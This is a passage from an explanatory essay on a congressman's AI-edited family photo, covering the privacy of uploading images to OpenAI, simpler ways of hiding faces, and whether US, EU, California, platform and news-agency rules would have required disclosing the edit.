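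The changes in Khanna's first picture were much larger. The AI distorted two photos beyond recognition and deleted the third. The distortion was closer to full replacement than to make-up, and the deletion protected the people in the third photo as well as covering them with a box would have. No published test shows whether software could still identify anyone in the two distorted photos. Novak judged the distortion by eye, which McPherson and colleagues found to be a poor guide to what software can do. The faces were probably well hidden, but Khanna couldn't have known that before he saw the result, and even then he could only judge how they looked to people.

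### The photo that OpenAI received

People can cover faces with a box, pixelation or an ordinary blur on their own phone or computer. Generative edits with OpenAI's software run on the company's servers, so someone using one to keep relatives' faces private first has to send OpenAI the unedited photo.

Whether OpenAI may train its models on the photo depends on the account used. For personal ChatGPT accounts, a user setting controls whether OpenAI may train on uploaded images. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, the setting is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, and turning it off protects only new conversations. Even with the setting off, OpenAI may train on a conversation if the user rates one of the answers, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI doesn't train on uploads from business accounts or the developer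 interface unless the customer agrees.

OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, it then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, but may keep them longer for legal or security reasons or if it has already unlinked them from the user's account. Deleting a chat doesn't delete images saved separately in the user's file library. OpenAI doesn't use ChatGPT's temporary chats for training but may keep them for up to 30 days.

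A limited number of OpenAI's staff and contractors may see what users upload, for example to investigate abuse or, unless the user has opted out, to improve the models. OpenAI asks people not to enter "sensitive information that you would not want reviewed or used". Khanna hasn't named the product, so it isn't known which of these terms applied to his photo, or whether another company's terms also did.

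OpenAI has much stricter terms for its verification tool. The company checks uploaded files only for provenance signals, doesn't store them unless the law requires it, and doesn't train on them. The critics who uploaded the first picture to the tool also sent a version with the family photos already hidden.

After the edit caused trouble, Khanna sent the original file to Jake Tapper. If Tapper himself uploaded it to the verification tool, the uncovered photos went to OpenAI again, this time under the stricter terms. Khanna presumably trusted Tapper with the file, but he wouldn't have needed to share it if the first picture had not looked fake.

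The upload probably did little harm to the family's privacy. OpenAI doesn't publish the photos people send it, and many phones already copy pictures to Apple's or Google's servers. Khanna also mentioned only privacy on social media, so sending a photo to OpenAI doesn't contradict what he said. Still, the relatives in the frames may have had no say in the upload, and it was avoidable.

### The white boxes

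In the second picture, white boxes covered the same family photos, and adding them didn't require an AI tool. Most phones come with a markup tool that can draw a filled shape on a photo in a few seconds without changing the rest of the picture. If the shape is fully opaque and the user shares a flattened copy, nothing of the face remains under it.

Mahloujifar and colleagues called the solid box the most private method they tested but also the most jarring to look at, and Khanna may have wanted a family snapshot without white rectangles. Cropping out the frames or taking the picture from another angle might have avoided that problem, if the room allowed it.

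The first picture didn't look natural either. The distorted frames drew attention to the part of the room that Khanna wanted people to ignore, and users examined it closely. White boxes would have been noticeable too, but most people would have understood at once why they were there.

Khanna's privacy defence is a sound reason for hiding the photos, and the first picture did make the faces unrecognisable to people who saw it. Privacy is a much weaker reason for using AI, since a simpler method would have protected his relatives better. He more likely chose AI for convenience. Someone used to giving chatbots small jobs might not think of uploading a photo as a privacy decision.

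## Whether an edit like this should be disclosed

No law clearly required Khanna to disclose his use of AI on the first picture, and his own bill wouldn't have either. The EU has the most detailed rules, and whether they require disclosure depends mostly on whether AI changed the meaning of the picture. News agencies are much stricter, and the Associated Press wouldn't accept even the second picture from its own photographers.

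### The AI Ads Act

The bill that Khanna and Senator Schiff introduced in July would extend a 1976 ban on posing as someone else's campaign. Despite its name, the bill requires no labels and isn't limited to advertisements. Under the existing law, *Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority* (2021) in the U.S. Code, candidates for federal office and their staff may not "fraudulently misrepresent" themselves as acting for another candidate or party on a matter that damages that candidate or party. A second ban forbids anyone from posing as a campaign to raise money.

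The U.S. Senate's *AI Ads Act* (2026) would extend the first ban to everyone and drop the condition about damage. It would also specify that misrepresentation includes using "content generated in whole or in part with the use of artificial intelligence". The bill doesn't define AI beyond adding "(generative AI)" after the term.

The first picture would count as AI content, because "in part" sets no minimum and the model redrew the whole photograph. But the bill wouldn't cover the post, because Khanna used his own account, didn't pretend to speak for another candidate and didn't ask for money.

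The bill probably wouldn't cover a complete fake either, because Khanna would still have been speaking for himself if he had generated the whole scene. In a press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Khanna said the bill would ban AI-generated content that "deceives the public about candidates or elections". A candidate who invented an afternoon with his father would be doing that, so Khanna described his bill as broader than it is.

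The wording about AI may not change much. In 2023 the campaign group Public Citizen asked the Federal Election Commission to clarify that the existing ban applies to deceptive AI content. The commission received more than 2,000 comments and decided not to write a new rule, because the ban was already "technology neutral". Extending the ban to people outside campaigns would matter more, since it could then apply to, for example, a prankster who used a cloned voice to pose as a candidate.

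Schiff introduced the bill in the Senate on 27 July, and the *AI Ads Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) followed three days later. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it, as Schiff has already done once.

A different bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Transparency in Elections Act of 2026* (2026), would require labels on political advertisements that use generative AI to make "any image, audio, or video footage". Representative Joseph Morelle and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July, and Khanna was not among the original sponsors. A family snapshot that he posted for free probably isn't a political advertisement, even if he is thinking of running for president. If a campaign later paid to promote the picture, regulators would have to decide whether redrawing a photograph counts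 as generating an image.

### The EU's exception for small edits

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI tools to put a machine-readable mark in what the tools produce, and requires people who use the tools professionally to tell viewers when a picture is a deep fake. Both rules took effect on 2 August 2026, but companies had until 2 December to start marking the output of older systems, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Khanna posted his picture four days before the December deadline.

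Companies don't have to mark an image if the AI only helped with "standard editing" or didn't "substantially alter the input data". *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) objected that these terms were too vague. It was unclear, for example, whether they covered Google's "best take" feature, which combines faces from several shots of the same group.

The European Commission (2026) has since written guidelines with examples of edits that need no mark, including removing red-eye, obscuring backgrounds and "pixelation or blurring of faces". The last is almost exactly what Khanna says he wanted.

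The edit he got is harder to classify. Under the guidelines, standard editing doesn't involve generating new content, and Khanna's AI tool generated a whole new version of the picture. Removing an object also requires a mark if the removal "changes meaning and substance of the content". One framed photo disappeared, but the picture still showed its subject, two men watching football. A regulator could reasonably decide that the AI had not substantially altered it.

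In that case, OpenAI added a watermark that EU law wouldn't have required. It has good reason to mark everything, since it can't easily know in advance whether an edit will be minor.

### Whether the first picture was a deep fake

The rule for users would be more relevant to Khanna. The Act defines a deep fake as content generated or altered by AI that looks like real people, places, events or things and that someone would wrongly take to be "authentic or truthful".

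The first picture meets the first half of that definition because it shows two real people in a real room. Whether it meets the second half is less clear. Under the guidelines, using AI to change insignificant details, such as removing a passer-by from the background, may not make a picture a deep fake, and hiding family photos is a similar change. An invented scene would be very different, since the guidelines classify an AI-generated image of celebrities doing things they never did as a deep fake.

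The first picture still arguably qualifies as a deep fake. The guidelines define authenticity partly by how a picture was made, and viewers took this one for an ordinary snapshot. A deep fake also doesn't require intent to deceive. But applying the term to a few blurred frames would be a stretch, because almost any undisclosed AI edit would then count and the exception for minor changes would mean little.

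Even a deep fake needs no label if someone made it in a "purely personal, non-professional activity". The Commission applies this exception to people who share deep fakes on social media in a personal capacity. Khanna could say he was posting about his father on a holiday weekend. But he posted on the account where he also argues about policy, while he was considering a presidential run, and a family picture can help a politician's career. The edit would be even harder to call personal if an aide made it as part of their job, so it could matter legally whether "we" or "I" was the right word in Khanna's replies.

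Living in the United States wouldn't necessarily exempt him. The rule can apply to people outside the EU who expect Europeans to see their content, and the guidelines mention deep fakes posted on the open internet. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. A European regulator is very unlikely to pursue an American congressman over a football picture, but the same rules could apply to a European politician who posted a similar one.

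### A label that describes the edit

Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), the label on a deep fake must show the letters "AI" clearly when people first see the picture. The code also encourages users to state on the label whether AI generated or modified the picture, and to describe the change, for example that AI altered a face.

The EU offers separate icons for partially modified and fully generated content. The law firm Philip Lee gives a face swap in a real photograph as an example of the first, and a completely invented video of a politician as an example of the second. X users would have learned much more about Khanna's picture from an icon for partial modification than they did from the Community Note. But the EU's code applies only to deep fakes and some published text, so it wouldn't require an icon on a picture whose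 edits were too minor to make it a deep fake.

About 190 companies and organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission, and OpenAI is one of them. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in Article 50 are mandatory. A hidden watermark doesn't satisfy the duty to label a deep fake, because people need special software to find it. OpenAI also warns its users that a watermark doesn't replace a visible label and can't establish whether the law required one.

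### California's rules

California, Khanna's home state, has a law on AI in political advertising, AB 2355, which took effect in January 2025. It requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence" to advertisements that qualify. An edited picture qualifies if the change would give a reasonable person a "fundamentally different understanding" of it than the unaltered version would.

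The first picture almost certainly fails that test, because someone who compared it with the original file would see the same two men watching the same game. The law is also limited to advertisements by committees under the state's campaign rules, while Khanna posted a snapshot and holds federal office.

Another California law, AB 2839, required candidates to label as manipulated any realistic fake they published near an election that showed them doing something they hadn't done. The law exempted minor changes that didn't affect a picture's meaning. It would have been the most relevant rule if Khanna had invented the scene during a campaign. A federal judge struck it down in August 2025 for violating free speech rights, which shows how hard it is for an American state to require such labels outside paid advertising.

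The California AI Transparency Act regulates AI companies, not politicians. Starting in August 2026, it requires large providers to offer a free detection tool and to put hidden information in the images their systems create, including the provider's name and the time. From 2027, it also calls for large platforms to show users this kind of data and stop deliberately removing it. In a case like Khanna's, that could give X users more to go on than a watermark, if the surviving record described an edit.

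### X and the news agencies

X has a narrow disclosure rule for AI. In March 2026, it announced that it would suspend creators from its revenue-sharing programme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated videos of armed conflict without saying so, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026). It suspends repeat offenders permanently. Khanna posted a still picture of a football game, so the rule does not cover his post.

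The 2023 version of X's broader policy on manipulated media covered "significantly and deceptively altered" content that was likely to cause serious harm or widespread confusion on public issues. It exempted retouching and other edits that left the basic meaning intact. Khanna's edit would have been allowed under that wording, since the picture confused many people but hardly about a public issue.

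The Associated Press has much simpler rules. Its photographers may not digitally add anything to a photograph or remove anything from it except dust and scratches, and they may not use editing software to hide anyone's face. The first picture breaks both rules, and the white boxes in the second break the rule about faces.

The agency is so strict because it sells photographs as evidence of what happened. Newspaper editors who have never met the photographer have to trust every part of the image, and a label wouldn't restore what an edit had removed. Most people don't hold a family snapshot to that standard. A politician's snapshot is somewhere in between, since news outlets often republish such photos, as many did with Khanna's. The EU guidelines similarly treat background edits more strictly in journalistic images than in advertisements.

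### The White House and the Princess of Wales

In January 2026, the White House posted a picture of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who had joined a protest at a Minnesota church. It showed her sobbing. The homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had already posted another version of the photograph, in which Levy Armstrong looked calm. When reporters asked about the change, a White House spokesman replied that "the memes will continue".

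The arrest was real, and Khanna's afternoon of football very probably was too. The White House edit changed only a small part of the photo, but it made a composed woman look distraught, and her composure was one of the main things the original showed. Anyone who saw only the edited version would have formed a false belief about how she behaved.

The AI Ads Act wouldn't cover that picture, because the White House posted it under its own name. The EU's definition of a deep fake would fit it well. Calling it a meme wouldn't remove the duty to disclose. The EU relaxes the rules on how the label appears only for "evidently" satirical work, and many people took this picture for a news photograph.

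One test these cases suggest is whether an edit changes what a viewer would conclude about the event. The White House picture fails this test, as does Olivia Reingold's photo, in which ChatGPT redrew the designer goods she was writing about. Khanna's first picture passes because, if his account is true, a viewer who believed the caption would have been right about who was there and what they were watching. California's "fundamentally different understanding" standard is close to this test, as is the EU's concern with meaning.

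The Princess of Wales's family photo is a harder case. On 10 March 2024, while rumours about her health were spreading, Kensington Palace published a picture of her with her three children, the first official photograph of her since her abdominal surgery in January. Within hours, the Associated Press, Reuters and other agencies told their customers to stop using the picture. The Associated Press pointed to a mismatch around Princess Charlotte's left hand. The next day the princess apologised and wrote that, "like many amateur photographers", she occasionally experimented with editing.

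People were looking at the Princess of Wales's family portrait for evidence that she was well, so they had reason to care about details that wouldn't normally matter, such as a misaligned sleeve. The palace didn't release the unedited photograph, so the public couldn't check how much of it she had edited. The edits may have been harmless, but they meant the picture could no longer reassure people about her health.

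Khanna's case was similar, on a smaller scale. His edit passes the test for someone who knows what the original file looks like, but his followers didn't. Whether an edit matters can therefore depend on how much viewers already trust the person who posted it and whether anyone else can vouch for the scene.

### How people react to labels

Experiments suggest that a label can make people doubt true content. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was about a third the size of the effect of labelling a headline false.

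The effect arose because people assumed that "AI-generated" meant AI had done all the work without human supervision. Many readers of the Community Note seem to have made the same assumption about Khanna's picture. The size of the effect may differ for a family photograph, which is very different from a headline, but people probably misunderstand the label in the same way.

Changing the wording of a label may help only partly. Epstein and colleagues (2023) asked more than 5,000 people in five countries what kinds of content various labels should apply to. People associated "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading, and "deepfake" and "manipulated" with misleading content, whether or not AI was involved. They seem likely to understand "AI-edited" the way they understood the first two labels, but the study doesn't show whether they would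 trust a photograph more with that label than with "AI-generated".

People who admit to using AI also lose some trust, according to 13 experiments in *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). Professors, managers, designers and others who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less than those who said nothing. In one experiment, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. But trust fell even further when someone else exposed the use of AI, which is roughly what happened to Khanna.

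Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024) concluded that public opinion alone wouldn't deter campaigns from using AI deceptively. In surveys and experiments with 7,635 Americans, they found that participants disliked deceptive uses much more than uses such as drafting messages, but hardly thought less of the party responsible. If they are right, voters may easily forgive Khanna's edit, but they might also forgive an image faked to deceive them.

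Labels on political advertisements can also hurt candidates who use AI harmlessly. Brennen and colleagues at New York University (2024) showed about 1,000 people advertisements by fictional candidates and found that an AI label made participants think less of the candidate who made the advertisement. A campaign that expects this will be tempted to leave the label off whenever the law allows.

### Every AI edit, or only the important ones

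The best reason to disclose every AI edit is that people often don't know what the AI has changed. Khanna says he wanted to blur some frames, and he may never have noticed the channel name on the television. If he had to disclose only important changes, he would first have had to find every change and judge its importance fairly, whereas he knew he had used AI.

A partial rule can also mislead people about everything without a label. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people were more likely to believe the false headlines without them. Similarly, X users who got used to labels on important AI edits might assume that an unlabelled picture was untouched.

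The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, has also asked for more labelling. *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* (2026) urged Meta to give users details about where media come from and to write separate rules for AI-generated content. The Board was considering a fabricated war video, though, and the case for a label is much stronger there than for a blurred picture frame.

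Labelling every AI edit would be a problem because AI is now part of ordinary photography. Phones use it to sharpen faces and reduce noise, often automatically. If each of those pictures needed a label, people would stop noticing labels, or would doubt millions of accurate photographs. Meta had this problem when it put "Made with AI" on lightly retouched pictures.

A disclosure rule could be limited to generative edits, which can invent details anywhere in the frame. It would then exclude noise reduction and most filters but still cover Khanna's picture. The rule would become harder to apply as phone makers add generative tools to their standard editing apps, but for now most people know when they have asked a chatbot to edit a photo.

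Those who would disclose only important edits can argue that an undisclosed edit is wrong only if it deceives people, and that hiding his relatives' faces left nobody worse informed about Khanna's afternoon. They can also argue that people should be able to protect their families without attracting attention to what they have hidden, and a label can attract that attention. This approach is close to the laws in California and the EU, and it reserves warnings for pictures like the one of Levy Armstrong.

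The main weakness is that the person who posts the picture decides which edits are important and usually benefits from saying that none are. The White House treated a changed face as a joke. Khanna had a much better case, but his followers had to take his word, and they could see that the television was wrong. A politician who discloses an edit gives people a chance to ask about it before they feel tricked.

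The narrower rule seems better as law. A legal duty to disclose every edit would cover too many harmless pictures, and American courts might not allow it. But politicians can reasonably hold themselves to a higher standard than the law does, especially when they use generative AI to edit a picture they present as a record of a real event.

Khanna also had a practical reason to disclose. Suppose that admitting to AI would have cost him D in public trust, that exposure would cost E, and that the chance of exposure was p. Silence is the better gamble only if

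pE < D

If exposure would hurt a politician twice as much as admitting the edit, staying silent is in their interest only when the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance is probably higher than that for a prominent politician whose picture has visible errors and whose critics can check for a watermark in seconds.

The wording of a disclosure would also have mattered. "Edited with AI" could have made people wonder what else was fake. "I used AI to hide some family photos in the background" would have fitted easily in the caption and explained the watermark and the strange frames, though not the channel name.
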